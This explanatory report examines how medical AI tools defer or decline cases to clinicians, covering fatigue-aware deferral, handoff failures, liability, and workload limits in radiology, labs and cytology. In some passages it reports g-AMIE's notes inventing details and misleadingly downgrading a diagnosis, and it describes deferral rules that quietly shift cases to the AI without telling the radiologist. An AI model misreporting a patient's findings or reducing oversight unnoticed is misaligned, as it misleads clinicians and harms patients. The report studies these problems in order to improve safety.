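| | Residents, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Abusive posts on Twitter | Steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
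| | Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| | Improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

The crowd workers' curves came from real people, and Mou and colleagues also replayed the workers' actual answers. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last could be due to chance. No other test in either paper used real human mistakes.

Feedback on recent results mattered less than the design suggests. Withholding all of it lowered the network's accuracy on the photographs by at most 0.36 points. The typical pattern over a session, which the network had learned in training, accounted for most of the gain. Feedback helped more when an expert had an unexpected lapse, but even in the deepest lapse tested, a 15-point drop lasting five images, it added at most 0.58 points for any worker.

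### Simulated tiredness

Both sets of results come from experts who tire far more than the readers in the field studies. The expert in FALCON's first example loses 30 percentage points of accuracy within a session. For the photographs, Mou and colleagues searched the records of 2,571 crowd workers and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their session. They based their simulated experts on three of these, so the test shows what the method can do with people whose accuracy falls sharply but gives little evidence about the other 99% of workers.

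The chest X-ray experiment is more revealing. It took its weekly pattern from a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents, which compared each draft with the version a senior doctor approved. Drafts tended to need more changes as the day went on, with some recovery around midday. The amount of rewriting is not a measure of accuracy, so Mou and colleagues scaled the pattern to run from 69.5% to 88.5%, the range of individual radiologists' results across different findings in another study. The drift was still too small to change the deferral decisions over the week. They then amplified it until accuracy swung between roughly 50% and 100%, and call the result a stress test.

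Tiredness changes who should handle a case only if it raises the radiologist's expected error rate from below the AI's to above it, which explains why ordinary tiredness changed so little. If radiologists' error rate rises from 2% by day to 3% by night, and is the same for every case, only cases on which the AI's confidence is between 97% and 98% should move from the radiologist to the AI at night.

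Declined cases might be an exception, because tiredness may reduce accuracy more on hard cases than on easy ones. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six reading experiments in which disease was much more common than in screening. As Backmann and colleagues summarise it, sensitivity fell and specificity rose during sets of 60 to 100 chest or bone images, but not during shorter sets of mammograms. A reader given only declined cases might tire as steeply as FALCON assumes, but neither paper provides evidence of this.

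FALCON could not represent that reader well anyway. Its simulated person is as likely to get an easy image wrong as a hard one. Its counter adds one for each deferral, whether the case took 20 seconds or ten minutes, and leaves out phone calls, clinics and ward rounds. Zhang and colleagues list the equal weighting of cases as a limitation of their method, along with differences between individuals. Those differences seem to be considerable. According to RSNA (2022), the North American radiology society, less experienced radiologists reading layered breast images asked for more follow-up scans later in the day, while those with more than five years' experience did not.

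### Results that arrive years later

In breast screening, EDA-L2D would also get some of its feedback much later than it did in testing. Even in the least favourable test of timing, the network received results every ten images. A biopsy may confirm or refute a recall within weeks, but a missed cancer can take years to appear. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, planned to collect missed cancers three years after their trial ended. A system that learned from results as they came in would receive data on a reader's false alarms long before data on their misses. It might therefore give a good rating to a reader who had become too reluctant to recall anyone.

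Some settings offer faster feedback than a confirmed diagnosis, such as a senior doctor's corrections to a resident's draft. But these corrections are opinions, and the senior doctor may also be tired. Without feedback, EDA-L2D can still use a pattern learned beforehand, but someone has to measure that pattern in the people who will do the work.

### Breaks, second readers and waiting until morning

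A more basic difficulty is that when the reader tires, both methods give the AI cases that it is unsure about. Suppose the AI is 75% likely to be right about an X-ray. On FALCON's first curve, a fresh reader would receive it, but a reader who had already taken 60 deferred cases would be only 73% accurate, so the AI would decide. The AI is the better of the two options, but the patient still has a one in four chance of a wrong answer. On the same curve, the reader would be at least 90% accurate the next morning. If a night's delay would do no harm, waiting would cut the risk of error by more than half.

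Neither rule can delay a case, because each can only assign it to the AI or the person. FALCON also cannot recommend a break, because its simulated readers recover only between sessions. A service that knows its staff are tired has other remedies.

Some evidence from night work supports postponing cases. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (2023) compared preliminary reports by a US company's remote radiologists with the hospitals' final reports. Daytime reports on advanced scans had much lower discrepancy rates. Health Imaging's *Radiologist accuracy takes a hit overnight, especially with advanced imaging exams* reports that the researchers suggest leaving such scans for the day shift when the patient's condition allows. The day shift then needs time to read them, or they will wait again in the morning queue.

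In the English screening study, the recall rate rose again after breaks of 20 minutes or more, with no gain in sensitivity. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the rates at the start and end of a long session would amount to 28,400 recalls a year. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers choose when to stop. They do not assume this applies to other kinds of work, and a doctor near the end of a night on call may well need a compulsory rest.

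A second reader costs more but protects against every kind of lapse, including those that a fatigue curve doesn't predict. AHRQ PSNet's *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) summarises an analysis of more than 800,000 mammograms in which a second reading led to fewer recalls and more detected cancers. The CO-OPS trial tried to improve on this by having the second reader go through each batch in reverse order, so that the two readers would be tired on different women's images. The cancer detection rate was almost the same either way, at 0.88% and 0.87%. Tiredness probably caused few misses within these short batches, which typically covered about 35 women.

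For declined cases, a hospital could combine the remedies with a simple rule. Once a reader has taken a set number, urgent declined cases would go to a colleague and the rest would wait. This needs FALCON's counter but not its curve, and an uncertain AI would not have to decide. But a small hospital may have no colleague available at night. The best available option there might be to let the AI decide and have a person check the decision in the morning, and a fatigue-aware rule could help choose which cases to handle this way.

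### Records of who was right

The two methods need different information about staff. FALCON needs only a count of deferred cases, which a hospital's software would already have. EDA-L2D's recurrent version needs a running record of whether each person's answers were correct. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use such records to monitor individual workers, and they want hospitals and other users to use the records only for deferral decisions.

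That restriction may be hard to keep. If the record shows that one radiologist's accuracy drops every Thursday afternoon, a manager responsible for patient safety has a reason to look at it, and after a missed cancer a lawyer might ask for it. The record could also be unfair. A radiologist who receives only declined cases will be wrong more often than colleagues who read ordinary lists, and a handful of results is weak evidence of anyone's accuracy. Staff who expect their mistakes to count against them might avoid difficult cases or recall too many patients, and the system would then learn from behaviour it had helped cause.

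Mou and colleagues also say that experts should remain able to override the system, because human oversight decreases as a model takes over more cases. A radiologist could do this only if they knew that the tool had stopped deferring certain cases. Both rules make this change without notifying the radiologist, who at the end of a long shift might notice only that the list of cases was shorter.

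## What can go wrong in the handoff itself

Even a well-rested clinician can decide only the cases that arrive, with the information they contain. In the experiments on declined cases, participants had the case on screen and knew they had to judge it. In a hospital, software must send the case somewhere, and someone must open it, understand why it came and accept responsibility for it. Researchers have seen some of these steps fail in clinics and others only in simulations. The remaining risks are inferences from how hospitals work.

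### Six handoff errors

A handoff can fail because nobody reads the case. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) documented something close to this at a Boston clinic. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a conversational system from Google, interviewed 100 patients by text before their urgent care appointments, and research staff emailed the clinician a transcript and a summary. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they reported having no chance to read either one before the appointment. There were 98 appointments, so the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 55%, depending on the missing surveys. These patients still saw a clinician because they had already booked. If an unread message were the only sign that a tool had declined a case, the patient might see nobody, though this is an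 inference.

A case can also reach a clinician too late. Beede and colleagues documented such delays in Thailand for patients whose photographs were rejected. A delay could be more dangerous for a patient with possible sepsis. If a tool declines to assess the patient at 2 a.m. and its message joins a list that a doctor opens at 7, the patient waits five hours, which may be too long.

A clinician may mistake a declined case for a cleared one. Jabbour and colleagues found more missed treatments when their model deferred, and suspected but could not confirm that some clinicians had taken the deferral for a negative result. An ordinary list of results could cause the same mistake without anyone misreading a message. If a nurse in an eye clinic filters the day's results for "disease detected", the filter hides patients with ungradable photographs along with the healthy ones. This example is inferred,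 not taken from a reported case.

The case may arrive without its context. Lynn (2019), in *Artificial intelligence systems for complex decision-making in acute care medicine*, imagines a hospital system that reports only "Sepsis detected--severity score 20". The doctor can't tell which test results are getting worse, or whether the trouble began after an operation. A bare deferral would give the doctor even less information. Context was also missing in a simulation with g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that takes a patient's history and leaves the medical advice to a physician. One of its notes failed to mention that the patient's next steps might require admission to hospital (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*).

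In the same simulation, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so its note misleadingly described gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A physician who relied on the note would have had a written reason to look elsewhere. This is worse than leaving out a detail, because a physician may notice an omission and ask about it.

Finally, the case may have no clear owner. If a tool declines to decide on a chest X-ray in an emergency department, the emergency doctor might wait for the radiologist's report while the radiologist assumes the emergency doctor has already looked at the X-ray. This example is inferred, but an arrangement at the Boston clinic could have led to something similar. Residents (doctors in training) needed a senior physician to oversee their final plan. Staff sent the AMIE transcript only to the resident, because they could not predict which senior physician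 would be supervising, so the senior physician might not have known the transcript existed. The study reports no error from this arrangement.

### I-PASS and handoffs between clinicians

Hospital staff hand patients over at every change of shift, so there is much more evidence about handoffs between people than about handoffs from AI tools. Lynn argues that passing care from a computer to a physician is also a handoff, and that the computer should give at least as much detail as a colleague would.

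The best-known attempt to improve handoffs is I-PASS, which gives residents five things to cover for each patient: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who restates the case and can ask questions. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested it in nine children's units in the United States and Canada. They measured errors across 10,740 admissions for six months before and six months after introducing the programme, at the same time of year.

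| Per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Adverse events that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23%, with significant drops at six of the nine hospitals, and preventable harm fell by 30%. Handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before. The study had no comparison group, so something else could have improved care over the same period. But unpreventable events hardly changed, as one would expect if better communication was responsible, and the physicians who classified each incident did not know which period it came from.

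As well as a template, the programme gave residents a two-hour workshop, role-play practice in handoffs and feedback from senior doctors who watched them. The study cannot separate the effect of the five headings from that of the training. A manufacturer that arranged its deferral message under the same headings would be copying only the easiest part of the programme.

Later results are encouraging but less certain. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program* followed 2,735 residents in 32 hospitals, where major harmful events linked to handoffs fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per person per year. The residents reported these events themselves, and only 58.6% of the surveys came back, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*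 (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that eight of nine quality elements were still better after 18 months but readmissions had not changed significantly, so complete notes do not guarantee better outcomes. Most of this research involved residents, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* treats the method's value for more experienced physicians as an open question.

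A machine could supply some parts of a structured handoff more easily than others. The table applies the I-PASS headings to a declined case.

| Element | What software could supply | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Recent vital signs and test results | A judgement of urgency, if the tool could not assess the disease |
| Patient summary | Relevant history, the images, and the reason for declining | Details that nobody has recorded |
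| Action list | The exact question left open, and a deadline | A choice of tests and treatment that the service can provide |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | Standard warning signs and whom to call | A forecast for this particular patient |
| Synthesis by the receiver | A request to restate the case, and a record of the reply | Understanding the case and accepting it |

*Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Agha-Mir-Salim, Alberto and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies published up to January 2024. Five covered tools that fill in handover notes automatically, and most of the others used simple technology such as electronic checklists. None of the 53 reported a successful clinical use of AI to improve handovers.

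Synthesis by the receiver is the hardest part to automate. An electronic receipt shows that someone opened the message, not that they understood it. A conversational system could compare the clinician's restatement with its own note, but if the note omitted the abdominal pain, the system would accept a restatement that also omitted it. A resident who had met the patient, by contrast, might remember the pain when a colleague asked.

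### Whether to pass on the model's tentative answer

Few people would object to sending the clinician the patient's history and the reason the tool declined, but sending the tool's low-confidence answer is more controversial. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) argues for sending it, in a method called guided deferral. An unsure clinician often asks a colleague, who offers an interpretation and the reasons for it. Strong and colleagues think existing deferral systems isolate clinicians by providing neither.

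Their language model reads a radiologist's written report and estimates the probability that it describes a particular disorder. If the estimate is too close to 50%, the system defers the case with a short text that gives the best reason to think the disorder is present, the best reason to think it is absent, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, an MRI report concerns foraminal stenosis, a narrowing of the opening where a nerve leaves the spine. According to the model's text, the report describes such a narrowing and a compressed nerve but never names the condition at that level of the spine. The model estimates the probability at 60%.

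Strong and colleagues tested the guidance on 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds who were not specialists in spinal disorders. Each judged the 30 reports on which the system was least certain. They answered first and saw the guidance only if they disagreed with the model, in which case they could change their answer.

All 20 participants became more accurate with the guidance, and on average they also beat the model. The second result is more impressive, because a participant who always gave way on these two-answer questions would only have matched the model's score. To beat it, participants had to keep some of their own answers when the model was wrong. They were more likely to switch answers when the model was right.

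No participant in the pilot took a second look without guidance or saw the model's answer without its reasons, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed. The guidance also could not help when the participant and the model made the same mistake. All participants had committed to an answer before reading the model's, which gives some protection against anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first piece of information. A clinician who sees the guidance as soon as they open a deferred case would not have that protection.

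The probability in the text may also mislead clinicians. In the pilot, the system chose which cases to defer using a separate estimate, calculated from the model's internal state. The two estimates were only moderately correlated (0.53), so a clinician could receive a probability that indicates high confidence on a case the system had deferred as uncertain.

The opposing argument is that a tentative answer will anchor clinicians, pulling them towards it however many reasons accompany it. Partly for this reason, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, recommend that AI tools give clinicians information instead of recommendations, at least until the law changes. Their team asked NHS clinicians working in diabetes and obstetrics to hold mock consultations with actors, using a prototype that only appeared to be AI. The clinicians generally preferred a version that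 showed relevant facts, such as the risk that the womb would tear during labour, without recommending a caesarean. One said that a recommendation "kind of reinforces that potential incorrect decision".

These interviews are good evidence of what clinicians want, but they do not show which version leads to better decisions. The stronger evidence against passing on an answer comes from the experiments on declined cases, in which both volunteers and clinicians became less accurate when they saw the model's unreliable predictions. Those participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and without reasons for and against it. Both sets of results could therefore be right, because a doubtful answer may do harm when clinicians see it before giving their own, but help when they see it afterwards with an argument they can check.

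### g-AMIE and the physician's review

g-AMIE withholds its answer from the patient but not from the physician. It asks about symptoms and medical history by text, and a second AI component checks each message for individual medical advice before the patient sees it. The system then writes a note in four parts that doctors already use: what the patient reported, what anyone has measured or observed, an assessment with possible diagnoses, and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician can read the whole conversation, edit the note, and either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

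Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with 20 early-career physicians and with a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, all under the same ban on giving advice. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with g-AMIE and both groups of clinicians. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and other physicians rated the results.

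| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct leading diagnosis, as scored by an AI grader | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message to the patient approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

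g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario, covering 64.2% of them. The human groups covered 40.0% and 51.7%. Its notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as theirs did.

The comparison is unfair to the human groups in some respects. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and usually tell the patient what they think, so the ban went against their training. They also had no training in typed consultations. The results are stronger evidence that g-AMIE can prepare a case for review than that it would outperform physicians at taking histories in an ordinary clinic.

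Reviewing a case took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text, though the consultation time comes from an earlier study. If each of the 6.7% of g-AMIE cases without an approved message needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third. It might be even smaller compared with a spoken appointment, since typing is slower than speaking. g-AMIE's notes were also longer than those of the human groups and took slightly longer to review, and reviewers said the work required considerable effort.

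The review did not reliably help. The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. Independent raters thought reviewers had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. But reviewers consistently corrected invented details, and they often added tests or a more urgent level of care, which the ratings may not have captured well. They also wanted more ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly, and a better interface might have changed some of their decisions.

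g-AMIE sends every case to a physician, whether it is easy or hard. The trial therefore does not show how physicians would cope with a list of only the cases that defeated the software. The system also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, by now an old model, so current systems may make fewer mistakes in their notes. The physicians' difficulty in reviewing long notes is less likely to have gone away.

### AMIE with real patients

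In the Boston study, AMIE discussed possible diagnoses with patients as suggestions to raise with their clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and could interrupt for safety reasons, but never had to. Clinicians who had read the transcript or summary found it helpful in 75% of cases.

Because the software was not connected to the clinic's records, staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, which took time. Some clinicians also disliked receiving the transcript outside their usual preparation time, because they had to review the same patient more than once. None of the 100 conversations needed a safety stop, but for at least 16 appointments the clinician had no chance to read the result beforehand. An automatic link to the patient's record might have fixed this, but better conversation by the AI would not have.

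The study did not test urgent escalation. Clinic staff had already excluded people who needed emergency care, and no participant needed an emergency referral from AMIE. Everyone also had an appointment within five days. A harder test would require the system to recognise an emergency, find a free clinician, and keep the patient safe until the clinician replied.

Vedadi and colleagues describe other systems that involve staff more quickly. A general practitioner must rate every reply from Mo, a chat service from the company Alan, within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and sends those it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Mo's deadline makes a late reply easy to detect. ASHABot's vote may catch one person's mistake, but a question sent to several nurse-midwives could wait while each expects the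 others to answer.

### Who answers for a declined case

A handoff transfers responsibility as well as information, so a tool cannot complete one just by sending a message. Someone has to accept the responsibility, and it is not obvious that they should accept all of it.

Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", who absorb the blame for an AI system's failures. The developer chooses the training data and the hospital chooses the product, but a court will probably look first at the clinician who made the final decision. The clinicians in their study expected this, and several answered "me" when asked who would be liable if something went wrong. Lawton and colleagues think the clinicians were right about UK law as it stood in 2025. The UK's product liability rules come from a 1985 European directive that fits AI poorly. The European Union has since reformed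 the directive, but because of Brexit the reforms do not apply in the UK. An injured patient, or a clinician facing a claim, would therefore have little chance of holding the developer responsible.

Guided deferral gives the clinician a tentative answer, and a clinician who rejects it may have to justify that decision in court. The record would show, for example, that the model estimated a 60% probability of disease before the clinician decided against that diagnosis. A plain deferral avoids this problem because it gives no advice to reject. This is a legal reason to withhold the tentative answer, even if the answer would help on average.

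Lawton and colleagues propose "clinician responsibility plus", in which clinicians remain liable but share liability for a system's failures with those who design, produce and deploy it. They expect this to improve safety as well as fairness, because a developer can correct a fault for every hospital instead of leaving clinicians to try to catch it one patient at a time.

Patients need one person clearly in charge. Vedadi and colleagues built g-AMIE on the principle that a licensed physician stays accountable for every diagnosis and treatment plan, as physicians often do when they supervise other staff. If responsibility is spread among a developer, a hospital and two doctors, each may leave a worrying result to the others. A named physician has a reason to read the note carefully, and the patient knows whom to ask.

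This is a good answer to the problem of cases without an owner, but accountability alone does not make a review effective. The g-AMIE reviewers were told to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome, and their edits still lowered the quality of the diagnosis more often than they raised it. The person in charge also doesn't have to bear all the liability. A physician can be required to act on a declined case while the manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective note.

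Both sides still need a rule for who is responsible before anyone has accepted the case. In the sepsis example, the tool declined at 2 a.m. and the doctor opened the list at 7. Suppose the patient deteriorated at 4. If the doctor became responsible when the message was sent, they would be blamed even though they had no chance to act. If the doctor became responsible only on opening the case, nobody would have been responsible for those five hours unless the hospital had accepted that responsibility.

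## Designing and testing the route a declined case takes

The hospital in the sepsis example could have found the gap between 2 a.m. and 7 a.m. on paper before switching the tool on. The usual method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which staff go through a process step by step, ask how each step could fail and how that would affect the patient, and decide how to prevent the failure or catch it in time.

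Teams often score each possible failure for how often it happens, how much harm it does and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives a worked example in which an AI hardware failure scores 5 (1 × 5 × 1), because someone would notice it at once. A model that is not robust scores 240 (3 × 8 × 10), largely because its errors are hard to spot. The scores are rough judgements, but they draw attention to failures that nobody would notice, and a declined case can easily become such a failure.

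### One declined scan, step by step

Suppose a tool reads chest X-rays for a group of emergency departments. Doctors act on its result immediately, and a radiologist writes the formal report the next day. The tool declines about one X-ray in ten, and a radiologist must read those within an hour. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Failure | Effect on the patient | Control | Sign that the control has failed |
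|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool receives the scan | The tool crashes and sends no message | The doctor waits for a result that never comes | The worklist treats any scan with no result after 15 minutes as declined | An hourly count finds a scan with neither a result nor a reader |
| The tool reports that it has declined | The doctor sees a blank and takes it for a normal result | The patient goes home with untreated disease | The message says that nobody has assessed the scan | A daily search finds patients who went home before anyone read their scan |
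| The case goes to a reader | It joins a shared list, and each radiologist leaves it to the others | Treatment starts late | The software assigns it to the radiologist on duty, who must accept it within 10 minutes | Nobody accepts a planted test case, and no alarm follows |
| The reader makes time for it | The reader already has too many cases | Treatment starts late | A second reader takes new cases once the first reaches a limit | Cases miss the deadline while the second reader's list is empty |
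| The reader decides | The reader misses a collapsed lung on a poor image | The patient gets the wrong treatment | The reader sees why the tool declined and can order another scan | A colleague who re-reads a random sample finds missed disease |
| The treating doctor gets the decision | The report arrives after that doctor's shift | Nobody acts on a correct diagnosis | The doctor now in charge must acknowledge the report | A daily check finds reports that nobody has acknowledged |

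The first control has to run outside the AI tool, because a tool that has crashed cannot report the crash. In *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, the software failed to recognise four X-rays (0.3%) as X-rays and produced no output for them. At 30 scans an hour, that rate would produce about two silent failures a day. How long the worklist waits for a result before it raises an alarm should depend on the tool's normal speed. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a system that returned 94.9% of results within five minutes, so a five-minute limit would have raised a false alarm for about one scan in 20.

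### An outage or a new scanner

These controls are designed for a tool that declines a few cases at a time. Suppose the departments take 30 scans an hour, the tool normally declines three of them, and the radiologist on duty can read ten. If the tool goes down and all 30 need a reader, the backlog grows by 20 scans an hour. After four hours, 80 scans are waiting, and the last patient in the queue faces an eight-hour wait. A second radiologist would only halve the backlog's growth. When the tool comes back, it could process most of the waiting scans, but some patients would already have waited for hours.

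The hospital therefore needs a separate plan for outages. It could have emergency doctors read their own X-rays provisionally, send the most urgent to a radiologist, call in more readers and postpone scans that can wait. It also needs an alarm, which could go off when the tool declines eight or more scans in a batch of 20. If the tool normally declines 10% of scans at random, this would happen by chance about once in 2,400 batches, or roughly every two months at this rate of work. In a complete outage, the alarm would go off within half an hour.

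A new scanner could cause a similar flood if the tool cannot read its files. It could also change the tool's answers without setting off this alarm. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's AI recommended recall for 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer scanner model, compared with 6.3% for an older model from the same manufacturer. The two groups of women may have differed, but the researchers treat the scanner as a source of the shift. The AI kept answering, so the share of declined cases would have looked normal. A hospital should therefore track how often the tool gives each answer on each scanner, and have people read everything from a new scanner until the hospital has tested the tool on those images.

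### Laboratory results that the software holds back

Hospital laboratories have long divided work this way. Autoverification software sends a blood test result straight to the doctor if it passes a set of rules, and holds it for a specialist if it does not. The rules are usually fixed, rather than based on a trained model's estimate of its own confidence, but held results, like declined scans, need a route to a person.

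*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes how a university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, introduced software that automatically releases test results that pass its checks. The software checks whether each result falls within set limits, agrees with related tests and is plausible given the patient's last result. When a result breaks a rule, the specialist sees which one. If the analyser fails its own quality control, automatic release stops.

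The software released 71% of individual results but only 21% of tubes, because the laboratory reports all the tests from one tube together and a single held result brings in a specialist. A healthy person who has 20 tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside the normal range. A manager who planned staffing around the 29% of results held would have far too few people, because specialists had to look at 79% of tubes. An AI tool that can abstain on single findings would create the same problem. If it abstained independently on 10% of its answers for each of four conditions, 34% of scans would have at least one missing answer.

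The median time to an emergency result fell from 47 minutes to 41, and the share of emergency results that missed the 75-minute target fell from 16.9% to 14.2%. These figures combine released and held results, so the held ones could have become slower without anyone noticing.

Much less is known about wrong releases. The Turkish laboratory did not compare the software's decisions with a specialist's on every sample, so Çinpolat could not calculate an error rate. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* infers safety from nearly two years without reports of obvious mistakes, which is weak evidence because a doctor who receives a plausible wrong number has no reason to complain. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports a trial run in which two senior technologists checked 151 released results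 and found no errors. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as 2%, which would be more than 800 of the 43,224 results the software released in the three months after launch.

### Cervical slides and the daily limit

Cervical screening offers a longer record of how automating part of the work affects people's accuracy. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on women harmed by missed abnormalities at American laboratories, where some staff read 200 or more slides a day. Congress passed a law the next year, and since 1993 the rules have limited each person to 100 slides in 24 hours. Birdsong (2012), in *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*, told a government advisory committee that no robust data supported the number, but that laboratories clearly needed a limit.

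In 2003 US regulators approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which picks out 22 areas of each slide for a trained screener to look at. If all 22 look normal, the screener can call the slide negative. Otherwise the screener examines the whole slide. If the device's algorithm fails and selects no areas, the slide is a declined case, and the screener must also examine all of it. Gutierrez (2016) reported in *Cytology Workload Issues* that between 3% and 6% of slides had only the full examination, depending on the device.

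Regulators initially allowed up to 200 slides a day with the device, based partly on extrapolation. One screener in the approval trial had a reported average of 230 slides a day but worked at the microscope for about 4.5 hours a day. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested full days of screening in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*. Three screeners worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe, then towards a target about 15% higher still. The screeners' colleagues rechecked every slide.

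| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Abnormal slides missed for every 100 found | 3.8 | 7.0 |

The rise in missed slides could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the fall in slides called abnormal is less likely to be. The paper's counts and percentages for the last phase do not quite agree. Adding up the three screeners' results gives 8.6% instead of 8.3%, which is still a significant drop. The sample was small, with three people in one laboratory, but Elsheikh reports that a second study, with three screeners and a different device, found the same pattern.

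Interviews afterwards showed how the screeners gained speed. Nobody had told them to skip full examinations, but they began to treat doubtful cells as normal, which spared them the slow part of the job. Two of them used a timer. They stopped asking colleagues about difficult slides because it took too long, and sometimes could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. A radiologist with too many declined scans might similarly save time by settling doubtful images quickly, and the high count of completed cases would not show that the work had been rushed.

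Later in 2010, the FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* changed how laboratories count slides toward a screener's workload. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected areas, one if the screener goes straight to a full examination, and one and a half if the screener does both. The total may not exceed 100 a day, and laboratories must not treat that maximum as a target. If a fifth of slides need both steps and the rest need only the first, the average slide counts as 0.7 and one person can examine up to 142 a day. When the device fails, every slide counts as one, so the maximum drops by about 30%, to 100.

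Opinions still differ on how many slides one person should screen in a day. PathologyOutlines lists daily limits of 25 to 50 slides in Italy, 32 in the UK and 100 in the US. According to CAP Today, the American Society of Cytopathology recommends that a laboratory's average not exceed 70, using the FDA's counting method, and that staff examine at least 15% of imaged slides in full. That minimum guards against the shortcut that Elsheikh and colleagues' screeners took. New York currently allows 80 gynaecological slides a day, and the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) apparently proposes raising this to 100.

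*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a British trial that compared manual slide reading with device-guided reading, found more of a problem in the guided reading than in the device's own decisions. Screeners guided by a device worked 60% to 80% faster but detected 8% fewer serious precancerous changes than with manual reading. The devices may have pointed to the wrong areas, or the screeners may have looked less carefully. Medical News Today reports that screeners found the guided work monotonous. One of the devices could also label a slide "No further review". If the laboratory had accepted that label on routine samples without a human check, it would have missed less than 1% of the serious precancerous changes.

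Such comparisons also depend on how rushed the manual readers are. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* (2013) re-examined three large studies. When manual readers had at most 50 slides a day and at least six minutes for each, automated reading was only 81% as sensitive as manual reading to abnormalities of any grade. A hospital that compares deferral with its present service should therefore record how busy its staff were before it introduced the tool.

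### Choosing the controls

Limiting declined cases per shift has the most direct evidence, though that evidence comes from cytology and does not show what the limit should be. The limit could count work instead of cases, as the FDA's weights do, so that a scan needing a search through old images counts for more than one that is only blurred. It could also borrow from New York's rules, under which a screener's limit covers every laboratory where they work, is lower if they spend fewer hours at the microscope, and depends on their measured performance. The laboratory reassesses the limit every six months, or every three months during a screener's first year with an automated device.

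A limit is dangerous without a second route, because once the limit is reached, the next case waits. The second route could be a colleague at another hospital or someone on call. The earlier queue calculation showed how much a second reader can help, though only by arithmetic, not in a clinical trial. If both readers are at their limit, the software should tell the treating doctor that no reading is coming soon, so the doctor can decide whether to treat the patient on the other evidence.

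The recommendation to name a recipient and set a deadline rests mostly on expert opinion. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, recommend that hospitals work out who will use a tool, when they will see its output and what else they will be doing at the time. The software should take the recipient's name from the current rota, because a consultant named when the hospital installed the tool may be on leave. The deadline should depend on the disease.

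Designers have good reason to worry about how a deferral message is worded, but little evidence on which wording works. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026), a conceptual paper with no data, uses the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to take the absence of an alert as reassurance. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an NHS radiologist feared that colleagues might "just dismiss the X-ray as normal" if the AI missed something subtle. A message such as "Not assessed. A radiologist must read this scan by 14:30" is hard to misread as a negative result. But the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had correctly explained what a deferral meant and still missed more treatments, so clear wording may not be enough.

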